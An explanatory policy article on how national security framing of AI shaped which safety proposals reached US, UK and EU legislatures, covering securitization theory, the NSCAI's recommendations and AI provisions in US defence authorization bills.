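# How national security framing of AI changed which safety proposals reach legislatures

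## National security framing and how a proposal becomes law

National security framing of artificial intelligence (AI) presents an AI issue mainly as a matter of protecting the state from adversaries, attacks or a loss of strategic advantage. Since about 2018, defence-minded commissions, officials, technology companies and campaign groups have used it to argue both for and against new rules on AI. Safety proposals are any proposed rules to prevent harm from AI, from testing the most powerful models to protecting job applicants against biased screening software. Legislators can also defend such rules on other grounds, such as consumer protection or civil rights. People disagree about whether the security argument changed which proposals the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union adopted, narrowed or dropped.

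The terms "safety" and "security" overlap in AI policy. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a scoring scheme for American AI policy texts, has a national security category that covers protecting the country from adversaries who use AI for espionage, cyberwarfare, disinformation or military advantage. A separate category, "safety and security", covers protecting people and the public from harm, with tools such as testing, incident reporting and outside audits. A senator could still make a national security argument for testing, for example that a hostile state might use a model to build a weapon.

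### Securitization

Political scientists have a theory of that move, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They called it securitization, the process by which an issue comes to count as a security matter that justifies exceptional measures. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition from Buzan and Wæver, in which a political community comes to see something as "an existential threat to a valued referent object" and so accepts a call for urgent and exceptional action. The theory describes how people come to agree that something is a security danger, and takes no position on whether the danger is real.

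In securitization theory, a "securitizing actor" claims that something, the "referent object", needs protection. The referent object is usually the state, but it can be a culture or humanity as a whole. An audience has to accept the claim, and an exceptional measure then follows that normal politics would not have allowed. If the audience refuses, only a "securitizing move" has taken place, as E-IR's textbook chapter *Securitisation Theory* explains.

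A recent case shows how these elements fit together. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign nationals, to Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic. The order barred only foreign nationals from the model, but in practice Anthropic had to withdraw it from everyone (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Administration officials made the security claim, the country's computer systems were what they sought to protect, and the exceptional measure was the sudden removal of a commercial product under powers that nobody had designed for AI models. The British defence institute RUSI, in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, interpreted the episode as a shift of decisions about access from open politics into "the narrower register of national security".

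The audience is harder to identify. Congress did not vote on the Fable 5 order, because older statutes had already given the department its powers. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the theory, distinguishes an audience's moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote by the legislature. In its example, Tony Blair won Parliament's vote on the 2003 invasion of Iraq without winning over the British public. AI legislation depends on the formal mandate, which legislators can grant without finding the security argument convincing.

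A proposal can thus be framed as a security matter without being securitized. If a senator gives a bill a warlike title and it dies in committee, no securitization has occurred. Congress can also pass a modest reporting rule after a security debate, by an ordinary vote and with ordinary judicial review, and a strict reader of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde would see little exceptional in it.

### Threat logic and risk logic

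Security arguments also come in two forms. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012), a paper on climate change, distinguishes threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies this distinction to 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. Those who use threat logic name an adversary and urge exceptional action, including secrecy, while those who use risk logic describe possible harms and urge precaution, such as safety margins.

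Take a single proposal: testing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, before its developer releases it. A drafter who thinks in threat logic might write:

> Hostile states and terrorists want American AI models in order to build weapons and attack American networks. No developer may release a frontier model until the national security agencies have tested it for these uses. The agencies may keep their methods and findings secret, and may stop the release.

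And a drafter who thinks in risk logic:

> Frontier models can cause serious harm in ways their developers do not foresee. Before release, a developer must test each model for such harms, allow a margin for error and publish the results. A civilian regulator sets the minimum standard and revises it as evidence accumulates.

Both drafts require testing, but they differ in who runs the tests, what the testers look for and who learns the results. The threat draft would not cover a test of whether the model treats loan applicants fairly, since no enemy is involved. The risk draft could cover it, but gives a busy legislature much less reason to act quickly.

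Actual documents mix risk logic and threat logic. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as mainly risk logic, though it names national security among the things at stake. The title of the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a Senate bill, reflects threat logic. But the bill would create an office to test frontier models for extreme risks from both misuse and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), according to MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, a notice from an advocacy group.

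Scholars disagree about whether risk logic counts as securitization. Corry treats it as a separate kind of politics with its own dangers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say it counts, but add that many AI proposals need no securitization of any kind. Regulators already require developers of drugs and aircraft to report on their tests, and did not have to declare an emergency first. They think a regime in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above some level of capability would probably need securitization. If they are right, the security argument should matter most for the most intrusive measures and least for routine disclosure.

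### Three routes to a vote

Any member of the U.S. Congress can introduce a bill. Members introduce well over ten thousand in each two-year Congress, and a few hundred become law. Each bill goes to one or more committees according to its subject. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether the bill gets a hearing and a "markup", a session where members amend the bill and vote on whether to advance it. Most bills never get out of committee. A bill that does needs time on the floor, which the majority's leaders control, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

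Sponsors therefore look for a legislative vehicle, a bill that can carry their proposal into law and is often mainly about something else. The most reliable is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The armed services committees write it, other members offer amendments, and a small group of negotiators settles the final text. A proposal about stolen AI models clearly fits in the NDAA, but the sponsor of a proposal about biased hiring software has to find another vehicle or persuade the chair of another committee.

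In the United Kingdom, the government largely controls which bills become law. Ministers set out their planned bills in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament, and they control most of the House of Commons' time. With a working majority, they can normally pass what they introduce. Members of Parliament outside the government can introduce private members' bills, but these compete for time on a small number of Fridays, and few become law unless ministers support them or at least don't oppose them. Advocates making a security argument therefore have to persuade ministers, usually before a bill exists.

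European Union law almost always starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The proposal goes to the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and to the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments. Each amends the text. Negotiators from the three institutions usually settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues, and then Parliament and the Council must both approve the result. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states alone. A government that wins a security argument in the Council may therefore get an exemption for military or national security uses of AI, whereas an American sponsor making a security argument would be hoping for a new rule.

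### Nine measures

Most of the safety proposals that have reached these legislatures, or tried to, contain one or more of nine measures:

- Pre-release testing: a government body or outside expert examines a frontier model before the public can use it.
- Incident reporting: developers must tell the government about serious failures, thefts and misuse.
- Power to license or block models: a public authority can refuse or withdraw permission for a release.
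- Security of model weights: developers must guard the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who holds them can run it.
- Published safety plans: developers must make public how they assess and limit the worst risks from their models.
- Developer liability: courts can make developers pay for harm that their systems cause.
- Protection against discrimination and surveillance: rules stop AI from treating people unfairly or tracking them without good cause.
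- Human control over weapons: a person, and not a machine, remains responsible for the use of force.
- Chip controls: the government restricts exports of the advanced processors that train and run AI.

Chip controls and model-weight security have a built-in security rationale because they concern what foreign rivals might obtain, while anti-discrimination rules involve no foreign adversary. If chip controls advanced and anti-discrimination rules stalled, that would be weak evidence that framing made the difference, because the measures also differ in substance.

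Measures between those extremes, such as pre-release testing and incident reporting, are more informative because advocates have a real choice of argument. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in late 2025, would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment. The opinion article in Fortune (2026) that describes the bill appeals to both American interests and the survival of humanity. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then investigate and require all relevant developers to tighten their procedures. The proposal calls the investigative power an "intelligence-gathering authority," although aviation regulators run reporting systems without such security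 language.

### Four claims about what the framing did

Supporters of the security argument say it made AI safety legislation politically possible when no other argument could. The policy writer Anton Leicht, who is sceptical of this view, summarised its reasoning in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025): Republicans had little interest in regulating a commercial technology, but might be much more willing to make a strategic one safe and reliable. Supporters can point to what happened after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. The White House ordered a voluntary programme, under the National Security Agency, to evaluate the offensive cyber abilities of frontier models before release. Bullock notes that the same administration had spent months dismissing such concerns. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte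 had failed for months to find a Democratic partner for an AI bill until Lori Trahan joined him. She wrote that Mythos had moved her to do so.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make a longer-term version of the case. They argue that a state that makes its companies guard model weights against China also keeps those weights from criminals everywhere. They add that national action can come before cooperation, as when governments gave up biological weapons out of self-interest and only then negotiated a treaty banning them. Leicht mainly worries that the shift cannot be reversed. Once officials classify information and companies come to depend on defence contracts, outside experts and voters can no longer check what the government does in the name of safety.

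Critics with a background in civil rights and safety engineering say that the proposals reaching legislatures under this framing reflect a narrower idea of safety, confined to weapons and hacking. They usually cite a British example. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, his department said the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be signalling that bias was no longer a priority. Kyle replied in a written statement to the UK Parliament that the name now matched the work the team had always done and that other programmes dealt with discrimination. If so,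 the institute's remit was already narrow before it was renamed.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, take the criticism further by drawing on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought nuclear power should add at most about one death a year per 10,000 people, with a design target ten thousand times stricter. He held that in a democracy technical experts measure risks and society decides which to accept. He also observed that military organisations and autocracies give most weight to dangers to the regime, while democracies also weigh harm to each individual. Khlaaf and Myers West see American AI policy moving towards the military way of weighing risk, with AI companies and safety groups deciding how much is tolerable. Their evidence mostly concerns the use of AI in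 defence, and they do not trace any bill. It is still plausible that a policy aimed at protecting the state would ignore harms to individuals, such as an algorithm wrongly refusing someone a loan.

The harshest criticism of the security argument is that it mainly blocked regulation, through appeals to the race with China. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes this case most fully in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He calls the reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice": a state must reach the most advanced AI before its rival does, and any rule might slow it down, so it should remove rules now and write them later, from a position of strength. Abiri argues that once officials equate leadership in AI with national survival, leniency becomes the only patriotic choice.

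Abiri easily finds people who make this argument. Senator Ted Cruz wanted America to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Google cited national security among its reasons for requesting preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, and OpenAI warned that state rules could weaken national security. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters said the country might otherwise lose to China. Abiri finds a similar argument in Beijing. China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the earlier draft's blanket licensing but kept security assessments and strict control of content.

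Abiri then examines the case for deregulation on its own terms. Its supporters expect a lasting lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. They assume that rules slow innovation, and he replies, drawing heavily on research into environmental law, that clear rules often reduce uncertainty. They also expect deregulation to improve security. He argues that it first helps foreign propagandists and hackers, then people trying to make biological weapons, and in the long run leaves states racing to deploy systems they cannot control. His title refers to the idea that any country that races ahead makes every country less safe.

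Abiri's rebuttal of the race argument is strong, but it is weaker evidence that the argument changed legislation. A quotation from a senator does not show that he would otherwise have voted for the rule, and the moratorium, the most dramatic example, never became law. Abiri's remedy is also a security argument, but one for regulation. Members of both parties in Congress use the race to argue for their policies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, from April 2026, describes Republicans invoking China to cut red tape and Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, invoking it to restrict chip sales.

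That last observation leads some people to conclude that the framing did very little. By early 2026 the Republican congressman Blake Moore was complaining that talk of beating China had become "commonplace". His colleagues had used it to argue for coal plants, mineral refineries and broadband permits. People who hold this view argue that a phrase used for every position can't explain why one of them wins, and they point to events, lobbying and party control instead. In September 2026 Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill. According to people close to the talks, cited by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, the main spur was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction, not of a foreign enemy. It also helped that Thune led the Senate majority and Cruz chaired the commerce committee. Semafor reported that Representative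 Ro Khanna, a Democrat in the House minority, had a tougher plan to certify new models and hold companies liable, but he had no comparable control over the legislative calendar.

Companies also change how they use the security argument in lobbying. In 2025, OpenAI cited national security in arguing against a patchwork of state rules. More recently, it has cited national security as a reason for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, while still asking for a single national regime.

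More than one of these accounts could be true. In the same year, the security argument could have helped proposals to secure model weights, crowded out work on discrimination, and given opponents of liability a respectable reason to vote no.

### Tests of cause

Telling the accounts apart means checking each measure for evidence that a security argument affected it. Timing is the easiest evidence to check. A change in a bill's prospects should follow the security argument, and nothing else that could explain the change should have happened at the same time. The spring of 2026 does not meet the second condition. Officials and legislators did change their positions after Mythos, but Mythos was both an event and an argument, and the dates cannot show which of the two persuaded them.

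Wording is stronger evidence of where a proposal came from. If a statute repeats the language of a defence commission's report, the commission very probably helped shape it, although a drafter may borrow phrases for a policy that Congress had already chosen. Shared wording can also be evidence against a security origin. Bullock found that parts of the transparency section in Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, repeat California's SB 53 almost word for word. So Mythos may have led Trahan to negotiate, but that text came from a state law on frontier AI transparency.

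The bill that sponsors choose to carry a proposal shows what they believed would work. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, listed its request for testing models that could pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) dangers under "AI and National Security", and tied it to the draft defence bill for 2025. Its request on developers' liability appeared elsewhere in the list. But a proposal's inclusion in the defence bill is poor evidence that the security argument persuaded legislators, because members vote for the whole bill, including soldiers' pay. *'Securitization' revisited* also warns that scholars have no settled way to tell when an audience has accepted a security claim. They have proposed a change in policy as one indicator, but policies change by degrees.

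The most demanding test of whether the security argument helped a proposal pass is to compare the proposal with a similar one that its sponsors defended on other grounds, in the same legislature and at about the same time. If the security version passed and the other failed, the argument probably mattered. But exact matches are rare, and sponsors who choose the security argument often soften the obligations too. A bill endorsed by a general may therefore have passed because its obligations were weak.

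## From advisory commissions to US statute, 2018 to 2022

Shared wording is easiest to find where advisers give legislators a finished draft, as American defence commissions often do. The most important of these commissions for AI was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress created it in the NDAA for fiscal 2019, which President Trump signed in August 2018, and gave it six months to report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018). The commission published its final report in March 2021.

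Congress told NSCAI's commissioners to recommend ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defence. The commission's *Final Report* lists the subjects they had to cover. Most concern strength (competitiveness, technological advantage, research investment, the workforce and data sharing), and two concern ethics and the risks of military use. Congress did not ask for rules on companies that sell AI to the public, so the mandate favoured building more AI before anyone had joined the commission.

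### The commission and its method

Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Four others held senior posts at companies that sell computing services to the government: Safra Catz at Oracle, Andrew Jassy at Amazon, Andrew Moore at Google and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. The rest included a NASA scientist, a former telecommunications regulator and Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' research arm.

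The commission began sending Congress batches of proposals with bill text attached in early 2020, before its final report. NSCAI's October 2020 interim report has about twenty pages of legislative language. The final report has an appendix of draft legislation, along with "blueprints" of the steps each department should take. Once it was out, the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, said that commissioners would spend the next six months getting proposals into the next NDAA, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

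Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, sponsored the commission's creation while serving on the House Armed Services Committee. According to a statement on Vote Smart, they added several of its interim recommendations to the fiscal 2021 defense bill, then wrote amendments based on its work for the fiscal 2022 bill.

### Principles that needed no statute

Some defence advice skipped Congress. In October 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the defence secretary, proposed five principles for the Pentagon's AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Defence Secretary Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020. Schmidt also chaired this board, from 2016 to 2020, according to the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group.

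He kept all five headings but softened some of the text. The board had wanted the department to avoid unintended bias that could harm people, but the Pentagon promised "deliberate steps to minimize" it. The board had also wanted people, or the system itself, to be able to shut down AI that showed "unintended escalatory" behaviour. The Pentagon kept the shutdown requirement but dropped the reference to escalation.

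Congress then built on the principles. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the fiscal 2021 NDAA orders the Pentagon to take steps to ensure that the AI it acquires is developed ethically and responsibly. This is some evidence against the claim that security framing always crowds out concern about bias. But the principles and the order apply only to the Pentagon's own systems, and a later defense secretary could withdraw the principles without asking Congress.

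### Recommendations in two defence bills

The commission's proposals on talent had the most success in Congress. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) lists two that entered the fiscal 2021 act, testing military recruits for computational thinking and training personnel departments to develop AI talent. A third provision allowed government laboratories to hire professors and students part-time. The fiscal 2022 act added career paths for digital specialists and a Digital Talent Recruiting Officer at the Pentagon. Congress did not create the proposed Digital Service Academy, which would have trained technical staff for the government. In CNAS's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), a set of comments from a Washington think tank, Ryan Johnson complained that hardly anyone was discussing it.

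The commissioners asked for far more research funding than they got. They described $40 billion for AI research as a "modest down payment", VentureBeat reported. The fiscal 2021 act authorised several billion dollars, but an authorisation lets an agency run a programme without supplying the money for it. The fiscal 2022 act authorised more. Megan Lamberth of CNAS welcomed it as a first step but had wanted larger investment in the computing and data that researchers need.

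Congress eventually acted on the commission's advice on chips, which others had also given. The fiscal 2021 act included parts of the CHIPS for America Act, a plan to subsidise American chip factories, and Congress supplied about $52 billion in August 2022. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* credits Schmidt and his associates with a major role. But the plan had its own sponsors in both parties, the semiconductor industry lobbied for it, and a worldwide chip shortage had shut car factories. The commission's related advice on restricting exports went to the Commerce Department, which could act on it without a new statute.

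Proposals on testing and evaluation produced the least law. For systems that the government builds or buys, the commissioners wanted the Pentagon to expand its testing and wanted NIST, the government's standards agency, to provide standards and measures and keep them up to date. In the fiscal 2022 act, Congress mostly asked for information: a review of how the military could use AI, with measures of progress, and a report on autonomy software in major weapons, with particular attention to safety. Stanford HAI explained that section 247 also required the defence secretary to tell the committees whether the department intended to follow each of the commission's recommendations.

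Nearly everything on this list instructs, funds or reorganises the government, and none of it requires a private developer to test a model, report an incident or publish a safety plan. This is partly because few people in Congress had heard of frontier models in 2021. But the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a sister body on cybersecurity, asked for a law requiring companies to report serious cyberattacks, and Laura Brent of CNAS noted that the fiscal 2022 defence act omitted even a partial version. A strong security argument and a willing committee had not been enough to get the requirement into that bill. Congress passed a reporting law in March 2022 as part of a spending bill, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

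### The National AI Initiative Act

The most important AI safety measure in these two bills came from the science committee rather than a defence commission. Senators Martin Heinrich and Rob Portman introduced an early version, S. 1558, in May 2019. In March 2020 the House science committee's Democratic chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson, and its senior Republican, Frank Lucas, introduced H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Its main purpose was to coordinate federal research on AI.

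Neither bill got its own floor vote. The House added the text to its version of the NDAA in the summer of 2020, and it became Division E of the final act, according to AI Law Wiki's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*. President Trump vetoed the whole act because he wanted Congress to change or repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for users' posts. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87, and the Senate by 81 to 13 on New Year's Day 2021, Inside Global Tech (2021) reported.

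Division E created a National AI Initiative Office in the White House, a network of research institutes, and a committee of outside advisers from industry, universities, nonprofits and federal laboratories. Crowell & Moring's *Advancing America’s Dominance in AI* notes that the advisers' topics included oversight of AI systems, "regulatory or nonregulatory". Division E also gave NIST two years to write a voluntary framework, in consultation with industry, for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy and for reducing its risks. The law firm Wiley, in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, put that instruction first among the act's many AI provisions.

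NIST published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It sorts an organisation's work on risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A developer who follows it first sets out who is responsible, then identifies how a system could cause harm and to whom, tests for those harms, and decides what to do about them. NIST lists safety, security, privacy and fairness "with harmful bias managed" among the qualities of a trustworthy system. The framework is about managing risk rather than countering an enemy, and it applies to hiring as well as to the military.

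The dates make it doubtful that the act originated with the defence commission, although several people have counted it as a success for the commission. MeriTalk, reporting on a defence industry convention where Stefanik spoke, lists it among the NSCAI recommendations that Congress adopted. But Heinrich and Portman introduced their bill two months before the commission's initial report, when Congress was already paying much more attention to AI. *The AI Index 2021 Report* found more than three times as many mentions of AI in the congressional record for 2019 and 2020 as for the previous two years. The commission may well have helped persuade the defence bill's negotiators to keep Division E. Inclusion in the defence bill clearly mattered, because it let a civilian bill that might have waited years for floor time become law within ten months of its introduction in the House, without its sponsors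 having to rewrite it as a security measure.

### Adoption rates and who counted

Sources differ on how many of the NSCAI's recommendations the fiscal 2021 act included. Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, told The Batch that there were 19, while *The 2021 National Defense Authorization Act Zeroes In on AI Development* (James, 2021) gives 17. Neither source gives the total number of recommendations the commission had made by then, so the share adopted can't be calculated from them. The Batch also repeated a claim that more than 190 laws in 2021 contained the commission's ideas. This can't be right, because Congress passed fewer than a hundred laws that year. The figure most likely refers to bills, since the commission said on Twitter in September 2021 that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", some of them already law.

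The Cyberspace Solarium Commission kept better records. Congress created it in the same 2018 act as the NSCAI, Langevin was one of its members, and its staff also wrote bill text. *Congress Poised To Enact Unprecedented Cyber Defense Legislation* (2020), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, counted 25 of the commission's 52 legislative recommendations in the fiscal 2021 NDAA. One of the article's two writers, Mark Montgomery, had been the commission's executive director. The usual comparison is with political scientist Jordan Tama's study of 51 national security commissions, which found that those not formed in response to a disaster had about 31 percent of their recommendations adopted in full.

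| Body | What the figure measures | Result | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarium Commission | legislative recommendations in one NDAA | 25 of 52 (48%) | FDD |
| Solarium Commission | the same 25 against all its recommendations | 25 of 82 (30%) | FDD, with the commission's total |
| Solarium Commission | recommendations implemented within a year | 22% of 82 | the commission, in FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025) |
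| Future of Defense Task Force | fully or nearly implemented after 18 months | 14 of 55 (25%) | the task force |
| Commissions without a crisis | adopted in full | about 31% | Tama |
| Executive-branch commissions after a crisis | implemented | about half | Tama |
| NSCAI | recommendations in the fiscal 2021 NDAA | 17 or 19, total unknown | James; the commission's former spokesperson |

The comparison between 48 percent and 31 percent overstates the Solarium Commission's success. Tama's figure covers all of a commission's recommendations, and 25 is only 30 percent of the Solarium's 82. Tama's figure also counts only full adoption, whereas about a dozen of the 27 provisions that carried the 25 recommendations order a study, review or report. Another renews the commission's mandate. The result is still impressive because it took nine months, and FDD puts the share implemented after five years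 at three-quarters.

It is also easy to credit the same provision to more than one group. In March 2022 the Future of Defense Task Force, a bipartisan group from the House Armed Services Committee, assessed its own record and listed the Digital Talent Recruiting Officer among its achievements (Future of Defense Task Force, 2022). CNAS credits that provision to the NSCAI. Both the task force and the NSCAI had asked for more technical staff.

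Montgomery attributed the Solarium's speed partly to luck. The pandemic had kept lobbyists away from Congress in 2020, and staff "looking to fill their NDAA trough" found his commission's text ready to use. FDD adds that the commission included sitting members of Congress, one of them a subcommittee chairman, and that cybersecurity had not yet become a partisan subject. A commission on any subject could have these advantages. Because the Solarium had them as well as the security argument, it isn't possible to tell from the adoption rates how much the security argument contributed.

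### What the NSCAI opposed and what it left out

The NSCAI rejected one safety proposal outright, a global ban on weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The commissioners gave three main reasons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of their final report. Countries had discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify a ban without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons, which no government would allow. And Russia and China would probably sign and cheat, while the United States and its allies complied.

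The commissioners also thought that well-designed autonomous weapons could spare civilians by identifying targets more accurately. They accepted that human judgment must be part of any decision to kill, but held that a commander who authorises an attack stays accountable even if the machine completes the later steps alone. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts this with the view of arms control and human rights groups, who don't trust fully autonomous weapons to obey the laws of war. The commissioners' best argument is about verification, since a weapon's autonomy lies in software that a rival can change overnight. But their own proposal for nuclear weapons, that the United States declare that only humans may authorise a launch and press Russia and China to do the same, would be just as hard to verify. They defended this pledge as stabilising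 even without inspections. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review committed to keeping a human in the loop.

Some defence legislators supported an AI treaty. The Future of Defense Task Force wanted to "win the artificial intelligence race" on the model of the Manhattan Project, but it also proposed a global treaty in the tradition of the Geneva Conventions that would limit harmful civilian and military uses of AI. Its 2022 list of notable achievements includes pilot programmes and new commissions, but no treaty.

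*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) gives the sharpest account of what the NSCAI left out. Ben Winters was a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group in Washington that had asked the commission for "express, binding limits on the use of AI". He argues that the commissioners paid lip service to privacy and accountability but offered no specific recommendations to protect individuals. This slightly overstates the omission, because the commissioners did ask Congress to require risk and impact assessments of AI from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021), which are the agencies best placed to abuse surveillance.

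But Winters is right about private companies. The commission proposed no liability for developers, no licensing and no ban on discriminatory software, although Democrats in Congress had introduced a bill on biased algorithms in 2019. Two nonprofits, GCRI and FLI, and a Berkeley research centre, CHAI, had at least raised their concerns about catastrophic accidents in a joint response to the commission's call for comments (GCRI, FLI and CHAI, 2020).

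### EPIC v. NSCAI and the charge of industry capture

The commission worked in private for more than its first year. EPIC asked for its records in February 2019 and sued that September. By then, according to EPIC's complaint, the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings without publishing notices, agendas or minutes. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act and had to release documents on request. EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) quotes his rejection of the government's looser reading of the statute.

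The commission then argued that an agency under that law could not also be an advisory committee, which must open its meetings and publish its papers without waiting for requests. McFadden ruled in June 2020 that the commission was both. The two sides settled in July 2021. One document EPIC (2020) obtained, a guide to best practices for advisory commissions, had no advice on openness.

In their final report, the commissioners describe themselves as committed to transparency. They cite five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, more than 2,500 pages of released records and 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. They don't mention the lawsuit there. The commission was open in these ways, but the ruling came after it had sent Congress its first batch of proposals, so the public could not watch the discussions behind them.

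The secrecy made another objection more serious, that industry had written the agenda. Winters points out that companies with commissioners on the panel stood to profit from the spending it recommended. CNBC, in an investigation republished by Newsio (2022), counted over 50 AI investments by Schmidt and his affiliates while he was chair. Senator Warren (2022) wrote to the Pentagon that his investments, and the lack of public disclosure, created the appearance of "influence-peddling and profiteering".

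Schmidt's spokesperson answered that he had followed all the rules, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any. Two commissioners abstained from the chapters on the Pentagon's digital foundations and on AI innovation because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat. The commission's defenders can add that Congress wanted people who understood the industry. The Solarium Commission also had six commissioners from outside government, and Montgomery estimated that 30 percent of its recommendations came from meetings with companies and other outsiders.

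These replies rebut the charge of corruption better than the charge of bias. A panel with few civil rights advocates and several cloud executives was likely to see underinvestment in AI as the main danger. But Congress had pointed the commission in that direction from the start, and a panel of professors with the same mandate might also have recommended more research, talent and chips. The strongest evidence of industry influence would be a proposal for rules on companies that the commission considered and dropped. The EPIC records that Winters describes contain no such proposal. They include a presentation on American competition with China and another on using AI and psychology to analyse video interviews.

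The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt, Work and Bajraktari then founded a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with money from a Schmidt family fund. Because it is private, the project doesn't have to hold open meetings or answer records requests. Winters notes that one of its early blog posts dismissed protective AI regulation as "FOMO" and "virtue signaling". By 2025 the project was hosting a large AI exposition in Washington, and that week Fortune (2025) described the big AI companies as welcome there "with open arms".

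## Safety provisions in the annual US defence bill

Congress kept adding AI provisions to the NDAA after the defence commissions closed. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, count nearly two dozen in the fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025. That act also had a separate subtitle for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

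Nearly all of these provisions govern how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies buy, test and use AI. Companies that sell to these agencies may have to comply, but developers with no government business do not.

### Why AI provisions end up in the defence bill

Because members vote on the defence bill as a whole, sponsors have long attached other proposals to it. Basumallik and colleagues trace the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, to an amendment of this kind. In the fiscal 2019 act, Congress effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. These proposals need not concern defence. The compromise text for fiscal 2027, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a division on water projects and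 another called the Fix Our Forests Act.

Proposals about the Pentagon still pass most easily, while the leaders of the commerce committees can object to rules that cover all AI developers. In late 2025 negotiators dropped an attempt at preemption, and MeriTalk reported that they also left out the GAIN AI Act, an amendment that would have made American chipmakers serve domestic buyers before foreign ones. The amendment failed despite an obvious security argument and supporters in both parties.

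The bill can also struggle to pass. The House passed its fiscal 2027 version in July by 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The Senate had not yet brought its own version to the floor that month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). But members fight over the contents on the assumption that some version will pass, and Basumallik and colleagues expected even more AI provisions than the year before, since an election year leaves few other bills that could carry them.

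### Directive 3000.09 and the acts for fiscal 2023 to 2025

Congress used the fiscal 2023 defence act to pass a largely civilian AI measure, as it had in fiscal 2021. The Advancing American AI Act, which came from the Senate's homeland security committee, required federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. It also required the White House budget office to consider the NSCAI's advice on responsible AI when writing guidance for agencies, and the Department of Homeland Security to take account of privacy and civil rights in its own AI policies. These duties concerned the government's own systems, but they are an example of civil rights language being included in a defence bill.

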